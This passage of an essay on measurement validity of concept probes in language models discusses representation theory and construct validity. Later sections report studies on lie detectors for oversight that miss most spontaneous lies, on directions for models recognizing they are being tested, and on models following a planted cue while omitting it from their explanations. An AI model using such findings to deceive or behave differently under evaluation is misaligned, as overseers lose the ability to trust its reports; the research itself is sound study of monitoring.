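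Encoding tests correspond to information, and use tests correspond to use. The rule for a pass has two thresholds, but no part of it covers misrepresentation.

### A noun taken for a verb

Harding includes misrepresentation because people want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In her invented example, researchers have further trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." Someone suggests the model took "waltzes" for a verb, as in "she waltzes".

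To test the suggestion, Harding uses a *correct* intervention. It pushes the probes' predictions towards the true labels and, like the ablation, leaves other properties alone:

$$D_{KL}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{KL}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g_Z(h(s))\big).$$

Here Z is the word class of "waltzes", and the true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1. Suppose a probe on the activation gives "verb" 80% and "noun" 20%. The distance from the true distribution is −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. If the intervention raises "noun" to 90%, the distance falls to about 0.15 bits. The researcher also checks that a probe for "danced" still gives "verb", and then looks at BERT's output for the sentence.

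| Probe on other sentences | Probe on "waltzes" | BERT after the correction | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | No reliable reading | Not tested | Probably no representation of word class at this layer, so no misrepresentation either |
| Succeeds | Noun | Not tested | This layer has the word right, and the error arises elsewhere |
| Succeeds | Verb | Rejects the sentence as firmly as before | The reading of "waltzes" at this layer does not explain the error |
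| Succeeds | Verb | More inclined to accept the sentence | h(s) misrepresented a noun as a verb |

Harding's definition doesn't take enough account of the probe's reading before the correction. Suppose the probe already assigned 97% to "noun". Raising that to 99.9% still moves the reading towards the truth, and the change might overcome an unrelated error later in the processing and lead BERT to accept the sentence. Taken literally, the definition would then imply that h(s) had misrepresented a word it had represented correctly.

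A common shortcut is to copy in the activation from another sentence in which "waltzes" is clearly a noun. Harding objects that this assumes the model represents the word correctly in the other sentence, which is the kind of thing the experiment was meant to test.

The film-review team could run a correction test on data it already has. The model misclassified 45 of the 500 reviews in the use test. If v was on the wrong side for most of them, and moving it to the correct side fixes the verdict, the team can explain the errors. If v was already on the correct side for most of them, most of the errors have another cause.

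Harding calls the three criteria building blocks for a theory of representation, not necessary and sufficient conditions, because philosophers with different theories will fill them in differently. She allows that researchers could treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. Her wording has also changed on a point that matters to realists. In a preprint, Harding (2023) wrote that whether a component represents a property is itself a matter of degree, but in the later version only the strength of the evidence comes in degrees.

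### Maps of Toronto

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a system's internal state to represent a feature: (1) the state carries information about the feature; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that would survive small changes in circumstances; and (4) the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The possibility of error is not one of the conditions.

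Yetman leaves it out because a correct representation can lead to failure and a partly incorrect one can lead to success. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably arrive if she uses it in the normal way, but will reliably get lost if she holds it upside down. If she keeps to the highways, she will do equally well with a map that has only the highways right. So whether a representation is correct explains nothing until we know how the system uses it.

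These examples are a problem for tests, such as Harding's correction test, that treat a better output as the sign of a more correct representation. They don't show that representation is possible without the possibility of error. Yetman describes the highways map as wrong about the side streets, and it is wrong even if no driver ever notices. Harding also concedes that treating an input as having the wrong label usually, but not always, makes the output worse. The remaining dispute is whether researchers should have to look for errors before they credit a model with a representation. There is some reason to look. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't misrepresent it. If a model has a state that is sometimes wrong about a review, and the model acts on the error, that state is more than a by-product of the review's sentiment. Yetman uses the state's causal role to make the same distinction.

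Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether a representation is relative to a task. On Harding's account, h(D) represents Z relative to D, so a verdict about classifying film reviews doesn't extend to writing them. Yetman thinks this gives up much of what makes representations useful in explanations, since a person with a map of Toronto can get between any two points in the city. The neutrino model is a good test of the difference. Removing latent 640, which responds to bright, clean events, clearly affected the head that predicts the error size but had little effect on the head that computes the direction. Harding can report a representation for the first task and not for the second. Yetman would first have to say which behaviours are related to cleanliness. Judging how reliable an event is seems to be one, and computing where the neutrino came from perhaps isn't, but we can't tell from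 the measurements.

Yetman's best evidence that such representations exist is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules. Even when a quarter of the game tree was missing from the training data, 99.98% of the model's moves were legal, so it can't simply have looked up sequences from its training data. When the researchers probed its activations for black, white and empty squares, only non-linear probes worked. A second team, using the same model weights, probed for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, and linear probes worked. When that team flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

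This sequence of events favours the realist. The most natural description is that the model tracked the board all along and that the first set of labels poorly matched how it did so. A strict operationalist has to say that the model lacked one concept and had another, and cannot say that the second team corrected the first.

### From representing a property to having a concept

Having a concept may require more than representing a property. A thermostat carries information about temperature and acts on it, but few people would say it has the concept of temperature. Yetman leaves open whether a language model's representations amount to concepts, beliefs or understanding.

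Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, sets a fairly low standard for having a concept, one that doesn't require consciousness or mental states. He associates concepts with abilities and distinguishes a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning. A network has the extension of "cat" if its activations sort cats from everything else. To have the meaning as well, it must represent some of the inferences that go with the word, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur and four legs.

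By this standard, the encoding test of v covers only the extension of negative sentiment, and only among film reviews. To test the meaning, the team could check whether the model connects a negative review with a reviewer who is unlikely to see the sequel, or whether it places "not bad" between "bad" and "excellent". Räz thinks there is evidence that networks learn such relations. Researchers who trained a network to recognize scenes such as airfields and hangars found that it had developed a detector for aeroplanes along the way.

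Belief has different requirements, and Yetman summarizes those proposed by the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein. The state must carry information about whether statements are true, it must satisfy conditions of accuracy, coherence and uniformity, and the model must use it as one would use a belief in deciding what to write. Coherence is required because a probe that accepts both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is not detecting what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein showed the problem by training probes to separate true from false statements using the activations of LLaMA, a language model. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate on the original statements, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance.

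Researchers can easily confuse concept and belief when the concept they are studying is "being tested". A model could have that concept without believing that anyone is testing it, just as a person can read about an exam without taking one. A direction that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones, like the one Heidari and colleagues found, might reflect either the concept or the belief.

### Which content?

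All of these accounts assume that a state has content, meaning that it represents something, but philosophers disagree about what gives it that content. Some point to the state's causes, some to what selection or learning has shaped it to do, and some to its connections with other states. Learning seems a promising answer for neural networks, because training has an explicit objective. But Harding points out that language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, and nobody has settled which stage determines the content. The same direction could have different contents depending on whether the relevant stage trained the model to predict the next word of a review or to satisfy a human rater.

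The evidence may also fit several contents equally well. Where people see a plane, Räz notes, a network may respond to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. He connects this with W. V. Quine's argument that the things people point to never fully fix what a word refers to. Choosing the best label from a list doesn't help if the right one isn't on it, and a researcher who starts from human concepts always has a limited list. (To make matters worse, several different directions may pass the tests for one concept.)

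In the film-review case, v might stand for "negative", for "would not recommend", or for "negative or very long". If it stands for "negative or very long", a high score for a long, glowing review isn't a mistake. So anyone who says the model misrepresented that review must first decide what v stands for. More reviews of the same kind won't settle this if the properties nearly always occur together.

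Even the word "measures" is open to dispute. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth*, call a test valid if the statement "scores on test X measure attribute Y" is true, and then try the statement out on IQ scores under three theories of measurement:

- If measuring means assigning numbers that preserve the observed relations between people, the statement is false, because people with different patterns of answers can get the same IQ.
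- If measuring means that a person's average score rises with their "true score", and the true score is defined as that average, every test measures itself perfectly.
- If measuring means that the scores depend on one hidden variable and on nothing else, the statement could be true or false.

They were surprised to conclude that the meaning of validity is partly a matter of choice. Borsboom seems to have given up this conclusion in favour of the causal definition. Someone who prefers another theory of measurement can still reject that definition, and would then judge v by a different standard.

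### Claiming less

Realists can accept some indeterminacy without giving up the view. Harding accepts that when two properties go together throughout the training data, there may be no fact about which of them a state represents. But even if nothing settles whether v stands for "negative" or "would not recommend", it doesn't follow that v might stand for the name of the director. Räz thinks researchers can narrow the possibilities further by combining methods and using synthetic data. The team could write reviews by critics who disliked a film but recommend it for children, and check whether v tracks the dislike or the recommendation.

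Yetman's bolder reply to the worry about correlated properties is that a correlate may be good enough. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond most directly to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain processes their signals as information about objects. This works because objects reliably produce those patterns. The reply works less well for LLaMA, where whatever the probes had found stopped correlating with truth when statements were negated.

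A realist can also hold that a representation plays a real explanatory role while leaving its exact content open. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many different starting points. If the squirrel represents the goal and the space around it, one explanation covers every route, whereas an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would be different each time. Similarly, a model represents sentiment if saying so explains a range of its behaviour that would otherwise need many separate explanations. This claim would be false if the model used one mechanism for film reviews, another for complaints and a third for letters of condolence, because no single explanation would then cover all three.

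Yetman admits that what needs explaining depends on people's interests. If we want to know why Saul is so good at making friends, testing him on jellyfish won't help. But once people have chosen which behaviour to explain, whether one mechanism produces it depends on the model.

Realists about structure make a still weaker claim, that relations among the model's states match relations among the things they stand for. Yetman describes a study in which Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then tested it on another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. They also rotated the colours, so that every code got a new name but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%, which suggests that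 it had learned the structure and not just a list of pairs.

That study covered only the model's answers, however, and Yetman argues that behaviour alone can't show whether a system uses a representation. A mother who reaches her children's school by an unfamiliar route may have a map in her head, or she may have tried every road. A structural realist needs to find the matching relations in the activations. Even then, a match is stronger evidence for colour than it would be for sentiment. Colours vary in three dimensions, and few other things have the same pattern of similarities. The scores on v run along a single scale, as do length, star ratings and temperature.

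## The construct-validity reading: a pass supports an interpretation by degrees

Psychologists had to decide what their test scores meant long before anyone probed a neural network. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a publisher should find out about a test before selling it. Some tests are easy to validate. If an employer asks applicants to move blocks around in order to predict how well they will do a job, the publisher can correlate their scores with later job performance, which is then the criterion for the test.

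Other tests have no criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagined a psychologist who suspects that counting the dots in a figure is a sign of compulsive rigidity, and who checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening a blotter isn't obviously a better sign of rigidity than counting dots, so the rating can't be the standard for judging whether dot counting is a sign of rigidity.

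The film-review team has the same problem, because nobody has a criterion for whether the model represents a review as negative. The team's annotators provide a criterion only for whether the review is negative.

### The nomological network

Cronbach and Meehl proposed judging a test by many predictions at once. Suppose scores on a test, X, correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition. If X measured ambition, it should correlate with students' career plans and values, and there would be no obvious reason for it to predict how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking. So if X correlates 0.55 with disruption by shocks, 0.68 with another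 anxiety questionnaire, and hardly at all with career plans or values, anxiety is a much better interpretation than ambition.

Anxiety here is a construct, an attribute that psychologists postulate to explain scores. Its nomological network is the set of laws in which it occurs. Some laws connect the construct to observables such as sweating, some connect it to other constructs, and some connect observables to one another. Some laws must involve observables, or nobody could test the network. On this account a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so psychologists learn what anxiety is by adding laws and making them more precise.

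Unlike Bridgman's operationalism, Cronbach and Meehl's view allows different procedures to measure the same quantity if theory connects them to it. No single procedure measures both the temperature of the sun and the temperature of the gas in a room, but physicists can speak of both as temperature because physical theory connects the two procedures to the same quantity.

Successful predictions support an interpretation more strongly when they concern very different things. Psychologists built one scale of a personality questionnaire to pick out hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Professional actors and hunters who had carelessly shot someone also scored high on it. A plain description that covers both groups is hard to write, but Cronbach and Meehl thought any clinician familiar with the questionnaire would have guessed both results.

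A rough calculation shows why variety matters. Suppose a pass on each of five tests is twice as likely if v tracks negative sentiment as if it tracks length. If the results are independent under either interpretation, five passes turn even odds into 32 to 1 in favor of sentiment. If all five repeat one test on similar reviews, so that a direction that passes once will pass every time, the odds rise only to 2 to 1.

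With enough evidence, a test can become more trusted than the standard first used to validate it. Psychologists first trusted intelligence tests because the scores agreed with teachers' judgements. But by 1955, if three teachers complained about the stupidity of a child with an IQ of 135, psychologists would ask what had distorted the teachers' judgement. In principle, a direction could likewise become more trusted than its annotators' labels, for example on sarcastic reviews.

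### When a prediction fails

Any prediction assumes that the test measures the construct, that the theoretical network behind the prediction is correct, and that the experiment tested the prediction fairly. When the prediction fails, any of these assumptions may be wrong.

Khan and colleagues have a result of this kind. Removing their emotion directions hurt the classification of tweets more than an equally large random change did, as it should if the models use those directions to judge sentiment. But on sentences from film reviews, the excess loss was only 0.66 points in the smaller model and 0.57 in the larger, and neither was statistically significant after correcting for the eight comparisons. Perhaps the directions don't measure emotion as film critics express it, or perhaps the theory is wrong and these models judge film reviews without using emotion. It may also be that 600 sentences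 were too few to detect a small effect.

Cronbach and Meehl left the researcher to decide whether the test or the theory was at fault after a failure, by considering how much earlier evidence supports each. But anyone who changes either one has to check the new version on fresh data. Until then, other people should not use the test, even if its inventor thinks the theory is at fault.

### Convergent and discriminant evidence

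In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this into a procedure. Researchers measure at least two concepts, each by at least two methods, and tabulate all the correlations. The evidence is convergent when different methods of measuring the same concept agree, and discriminant when measures of different concepts agree less.

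The film-review team might measure two concepts, negativity and emotional intensity, across 500 reviews. One method is the score on a direction, and the other is a rating that the model writes when asked. The invented results are:

| | Negativity, direction | Intensity, direction | Negativity, written | Intensity, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity, direction | (0.95) | | | |
| Intensity, direction | 0.45 | (0.90) | | |
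| Negativity, written | **0.70** | 0.20 | (0.92) | |
| Intensity, written | 0.15 | **0.35** | 0.40 | (0.88) |

The figures in brackets show how well each measure agrees with a second version of itself, such as a direction found from the other half of the labelled data. The bold figures are the convergent evidence. This evidence is good for negativity, whose two measures correlate at 0.70, well above any correlation between different concepts. The two measures of intensity correlate at 0.35, which is less than the 0.45 between the two directions, even though the directions are supposed to measure different things. Much of what the intensity direction measures may therefore come from the method, for instance from something that affects all scores at that layer.

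The team can get sharper discriminant evidence about a direction by holding the target concept fixed and varying one nuisance attribute, as the neutrino researchers did with their matched controls.

Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the concept. Cronbach and Meehl take a creativity test and assume that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity is 36%, so that share lies between 36% and 84%. The team could set similar limits for v and length, but only with reviews in which length and negativity are unrelated.

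*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's method to AI benchmarks, comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly, while benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. The accuracy score of BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

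Desai and colleagues note that two benchmarks may agree only weakly because one is bad or because "bias" covers several different things. There is also no validated benchmark to compare the others with, so they compared each benchmark with a whole group. Concept directions have the same difficulty, and there are usually only one or two other directions to compare with.

### From the test to the interpretation

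Cronbach and Meehl remarked that researchers validate a principle for making inferences, not a test. Forty years later, this was the field's central idea. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes validity as a property of what the scores mean and of the actions people base on them. A test has no validity of its own, because its scores also depend on who takes it and in what setting.

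Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct, as v's test does by covering only film reviews. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the scores, as length might affect v. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) evaluates how sensitive concept probes are to such nuisance attributes. What counts as irrelevant depends on the interpretation. Skill in explaining mathematics contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what American teachers call "mathematical power". Whether a critic recommends the film is a nuisance attribute if v stands for negative feeling, but part of the concept if v stands for an unfavourable verdict.

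Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, asks for the whole argument in writing. On the approach that Kane developed, researchers list the inferences that lead from the observed performance to a decision, along with the assumption behind each, and then check whether the list is complete and its assumptions are plausible. For the company that wants to find angry emails with v, the list might be:

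1. The 1,000 held-out reviews are typical of film reviews in general. Random sampling supports this.
2. High scores on film reviews reflect negative sentiment. The AUROC of 0.93 supports this, but length could explain part of it.
3. High scores on emails reflect negative sentiment too. The AUROC of 0.61 on emails is strong evidence against relying on this.
4. A manager should read the emails that v flags. This assumes that false alarms are cheap and that angry customers write negative emails.

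The interpretation for film reviews can survive even though the use for emails fails at the third step.

Current professional standards combine interpretation and use in the same way. Shepard (2016) reports in *Evaluating test validity* that three American professional bodies define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this puts two incompatible concerns under one word. The objection has some merit, because matched controls can help show what v measures but not whether a company ought to screen its customers' emails.

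### A small network for negative sentiment

Nobody has written a full network for v, but a short one is easy to draft, partly because psychologists have long studied emotion. They often describe feelings by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (excited or calm). If v stands for negative sentiment, five predictions follow.

| Prediction | A pass counts against the idea that v tracks | A failure might instead mean that |
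|---|---|---|
| v lines up with a valence direction built from emotion labels | Opinions about films only | The emotion labels gave a poor direction |
| Calm and excited reviews that are equally favourable get similar scores | Strong language | The reviews were not equally favourable |
| Changing "dreadful" to "not dreadful" lowers the score | Individual negative words | The team measured the score at too early a layer |
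| Early layers respond to "dreadful" alone, and later layers take account of "not" | A simple word count passed along from the input | The model resolves negation early |
| Adding v to the activations makes the model's stories gloomier | Something only the classification task needs | The push was too weak or at the wrong layer |

The prediction about layers is the weakest because there is little theory about where a model should resolve negation. Failing it would count less against the interpretation than failing the prediction about stories.

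Several recent studies have tested predictions like these, though on different models and directions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These directions varied mainly along a dimension that correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81 over 45 emotions), and the next dimension correlated with ratings of arousal (0.66). They regarded this as a sanity check, since the emotion words alone might show a similar structure.

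Their edits are harder to explain away. When they changed only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, from 1,000 mg to 8,000 mg, the score for "terrified" rose in the later layers. They also compared "feeling" an emotion with "not feeling" it. The scores at the emotion word were similar in the early layers, but the score for the negated version fell almost to zero in the late layers.

To test behaviour, they had the model choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities by Elo score, as chess players are ranked. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Choosing an activity is a very different task from classifying a review, so by Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning this result deserves extra weight.

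*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) supplies discriminant evidence. Steering along the valence direction moved the valence of the model's writing by about 0.75 in either direction on a scale from 1 to 5, while steering along the arousal direction left valence almost unchanged. However, steering towards either pleasant or unpleasant text also raised the text's arousal. A network drawn from human psychology predicts this overlap, because people rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing than neutral language. The overlap is a small failure only on a simple view of discriminant evidence. The paper's sentiment measure scores text with a word list, so a change in vocabulary alone could produce part of the effect.

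The link between emotion and sentiment is less clear in the Qwen models. Khan and colleagues built a valence direction from emotion labels and compared it with a direction built from sentiment labels. Their cosine similarity was only 0.04 to 0.23, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. After they removed from the emotion directions the pattern that dominates the model's activations on neutral text, the similarity rose to between 0.55 and 0.72. The cleaned direction also moved the model's sentiment judgements more than any of 50 random directions at every strength, which the original had failed to do. This second result makes it less likely that the test was simply adjusted until it gave the desired answer, and more likely that the low similarity came from a faulty measurement. However, cleaning did not consistently help probes predict sentiment from the emotion scores.

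A pass can also stop supporting an interpretation when someone checks another part of the network. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to identify a character's emotion even when the character hides it or talks about something else. The probe easily passed an encoding test. It chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time on held-out dialogues, while guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. But when they searched a large set of ordinary documents, few of the highest-scoring passages had any recognizable emotional content. They concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data.

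### Does the case for networks carry over to directions?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts of validity for claims that language models can reason or understand other minds. He calls Borsboom's account causal, Messick's and Kane's inferential, and Cronbach and Meehl's nomological, and he prefers the nomological one.

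For a reasoning benchmark, Freiesleben would start with a network from human psychology, in which people who reason well also tend to have good working memory but are not especially good with emotions. Researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task, such as continuing a number sequence, and combine the results into a reasoning score. They would then check whether, across many models, this score correlates with other scores as the network predicts. If it doesn't, he would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

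His main objection to the causal account is that it requires abilities to exist inside the model, and it's unclear what that would mean for reasoning. He considers the reply that interpretability researchers could find these abilities, and answers that they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things such as Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. That answer is fair for reasoning but weaker for negative sentiment, which is much closer to the narrow cases.

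Another of his arguments fails for directions. He points out that a defender of the causal account could identify an ability with the behaviour itself, but then there would be no causes left to study, because a model's behaviour on one task doesn't cause its behaviour on another. But activations do cause outputs. A researcher can edit a word and see the score on v change, then change the score and see the output change. So the network for v can include causal laws. Cronbach and Meehl would have welcomed them, since they thought retesting people after an experimental intervention told researchers more than retesting them after uncontrolled experience. Including causal laws removes much of the difference between the nomological and causal accounts.

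His complaint about the inferential account does apply here. Kane's method requires the team to state the inference from the score to negative sentiment, but it doesn't define negative sentiment or specify what else should go with it. They need a network for that, and Freiesleben notes that Kane agrees when the construct is theoretical.

Benchmark scores can correlate across models because we can run the same benchmark on every model. The direction v exists in only one model, so we can correlate it with other measures only across that model's inputs. Even a well-supported network for v therefore covers only the states of that model.

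### A control for each kind of evidence

Interventions help only if researchers know why they had an effect. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for this and applies it to models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, most of the models almost never mentioned the cue. These results don't show whether the computation that writes the explanation still uses it.

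Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence for such a claim, and Eftekharizadeh pairs each with a control that removes the identity of the cue:

- If a few components of the network carry most of the effect, compare them with other components that are equally important in general.
- If copying activations from the answer into the explanation has an effect, copy activations that carry a different cue.
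- If a direction predicts the cue and changing it has an effect, find another direction by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels.

The claim then rests on the difference

$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0),$$

where Δ(I_C) is the effect of the intervention on the cue and Δ(I₀) is the effect of its control.

In the most impressive case, a direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, and changing it had a clearly larger effect than changing a random direction of matching geometry. Most researchers would have counted that as a pass, but the directions with scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. None of the three kinds of evidence passed its control in the three main models. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts, which weakens the result.

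Eftekharizadeh treats a pass as necessary but not sufficient for the causal claim. A failure means only "not established", because the model might use the cue by a route that nobody tested. This fits the construct-validity reading well but covers only one part of it. A good control makes a single link in the network more trustworthy without adding the other links, so a direction could pass with perfect specificity on film reviews and still have no known connection to emails or emotion.

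### The realist objection: coherence is not truth

A network can be coherent even if its interpretation of a score is wrong. Suppose v tracks whether a critic would recommend the film. It might still correlate with valence, fall when someone adds "not", and make stories gloomier. Borsboom and colleagues argued that few terms in psychology have a network rich enough to pick out a single attribute, and that even large correlations don't show that an attribute causes the scores.

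Freiesleben replies that a causal structure would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. That is slightly too strong, because Cronbach and Meehl had already noted that two good tests of the same construct may hardly correlate if a second attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. Intervention offers a better reply, because the team can add a prediction that differs between "negative" and "would not recommend", then edit reviews to test it.

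Someone can believe that the model either has the concept or lacks it and still use the network as evidence, so it is also unfair to say that the construct-validity reading replaces truth with coherence. Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay (2025), in *Measuring Constructs*, describe realist, empiricist and pragmatist views of measurement, and people with any of these views can test a network. They will disagree when two interpretations fit every test so far. Cronbach and Meehl call such interpretations equally defensible for the time being, but a realist will insist that one of them may already be false.

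### The operationalist objection: there is no network

Operationalists also complain, more practically, that most machine concepts have little or no network. Even psychologists find networks hard to build. Larsen, Yan and colleagues (2025) call this an unsolved challenge 70 years after Cronbach and Meehl. In *ALIGNS*, they used a language model to generate networks with more than 550,000 questionnaire items and other indicators.

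Applying a human network to a model is risky too. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), the links between a language model's personality scores and its other behaviour can appear or disappear depending on the task, and can even reverse. In simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority orders people to give electric shocks to a learner, models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt.

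Cronbach and Meehl expected a new construct to have few connections and a vague meaning. They thought a sketch of the network was enough to start with, as long as it led to predictions that could fail. The network for negative sentiment is already more than a sketch. The reversed result also shows that a borrowed network can fail, which makes it worth testing. But researchers can't explain away each failure by redrawing the network and then count the old data in favour of the new version.

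The objection is much stronger for a concept like being tested, because researchers don't agree on what the words cover. One may mean that a prompt looks like a benchmark, and another that the model represents itself as being evaluated. Cronbach and Meehl saw the same difficulty with aggressiveness. If one psychologist counts only open assaults and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it isn't. Until researchers write down which meaning they intend and what should follow from it, a pass for a being-tested direction supports little beyond the claim that the direction passed. A modest operationalist would report much the same thing, but even a rough network suggests what to test next. Researchers could, for instance, tell the model that a benchmark-like prompt comes from a real user and see whether the score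 changes.

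## How the verdict changes with the test inputs

A direction can pass a test on one set of inputs and fail on another while the model, the direction and the pass mark all stay the same. Suppose a detector based on v finds 98% of openly negative film reviews but only 40% of sarcastic ones, and the team wants it to find at least 90% of all negative reviews. If p is the share of negative reviews that are open about it, the detector finds a share of

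$$0.98\,p + 0.40\,(1-p) .$$

The detector scores 95.1% and passes when 95% of the reviews are open and 5% are sarcastic. With half of each, it scores 69% and fails. The verdict changes at about p = 0.86, so a team will report a failure if more than about 14% of its test reviews are sarcastic, and a pass if fewer are.

The overall AUROC is likewise the average of the AUROCs for open and sarcastic negative reviews, weighted by their shares, if both kinds are compared with the same non-negative reviews. A detector can therefore miss nearly every case of a rare kind and still get an excellent result.

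In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a lie detector on the activations of Llama models. Its AUROC was 0.94 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the lies in the test set came from models that the researchers had instructed to deceive. Spontaneous lies accounted for 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 lies and 122 of the larger model's 2,928, and the detector flagged 9% and 2% of these, respectively. Because only 4% of the larger model's lies were spontaneous, a detector that was perfect on instructed lies and guessed at random on spontaneous ones would also score 0.98.

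Because the spontaneous lies are subtle, Hollinsworth and colleagues don't conclude that the detector is broken. In one case, about explosives hidden in donated goods, the admission of failure in the supposedly deceptive answer is worded almost the same as in the truthful one. Some of these answers may not be lies. Still, a developer who used the detector on a model that nobody had told to lie would encounter only spontaneous lies.

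### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

In these examples the direction stays fixed and the test cases change. But researchers also need inputs to find a direction, and in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined how much those inputs matter. The target concept was "being tested", which matters for safety because a model that recognizes a test might behave differently in it.

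Noël wrote six short texts telling a model that someone is evaluating it and six telling it that it is in ordinary use, which make 36 pairs of framings. The task text was the same in every framing, so only the framing could make a difference. For each pair, Noël subtracted the model's average activation under the ordinary framing from its average under the evaluation framing to get a direction. Noël then tested every direction on the same 400 prompts from a public dataset, which labels each prompt as testing or deployment. A direction's score is how far its AUROC is from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest.

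The main comparison covers four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows AUROCs (the scores plus 0.5) for one evaluation framing, in which an oversight team is watching the session, paired with three ordinary ones. The last column shows the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size. AUROCs above 0.70 are in bold.

| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
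|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a user's job | 0.670 | 0.676 | 0.689 | **0.717** | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.658 | 0.670 | **0.747** | 0.630 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | **0.742** | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.688 | −0.82 |

If the pass mark had been 0.70, exactly one model would have passed under each framing, a different one each time. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation with size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

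A correlation over four models could easily be noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the 400 prompts into halves and compared each framing's slopes on the two halves. The slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for the smaller number of prompts in each half, so a given framing produces much the same trend on both halves.

Strange framings don't seem to explain Noël's range, because two earlier reported correlations lie within it. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that this score rises with model size, and Manek reported the opposite trend in 2026. The positive trend doesn't seem to be a simple error either. It fell only from +0.600 to +0.561 under the one correction that Noël could apply, for picking the best layer. However, the 36 pairs are a designed set rather than a sample of what researchers write, so the exact width of the range is specific to this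 set.

Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations again took both signs, ranging from −0.622 to +0.999 for Qwen3, with 67% positive, and from −0.843 to +0.995 for OLMo-2, with 83% positive. A researcher who picked one framing at random would get the less common sign about two times in five with Qwen2.5 and one time in six with OLMo-2.

Test scores depend even on small procedural details that published descriptions often leave out, such as whether to drop blank tokens or which newline character to use. Noël tried 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted the published description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other component.

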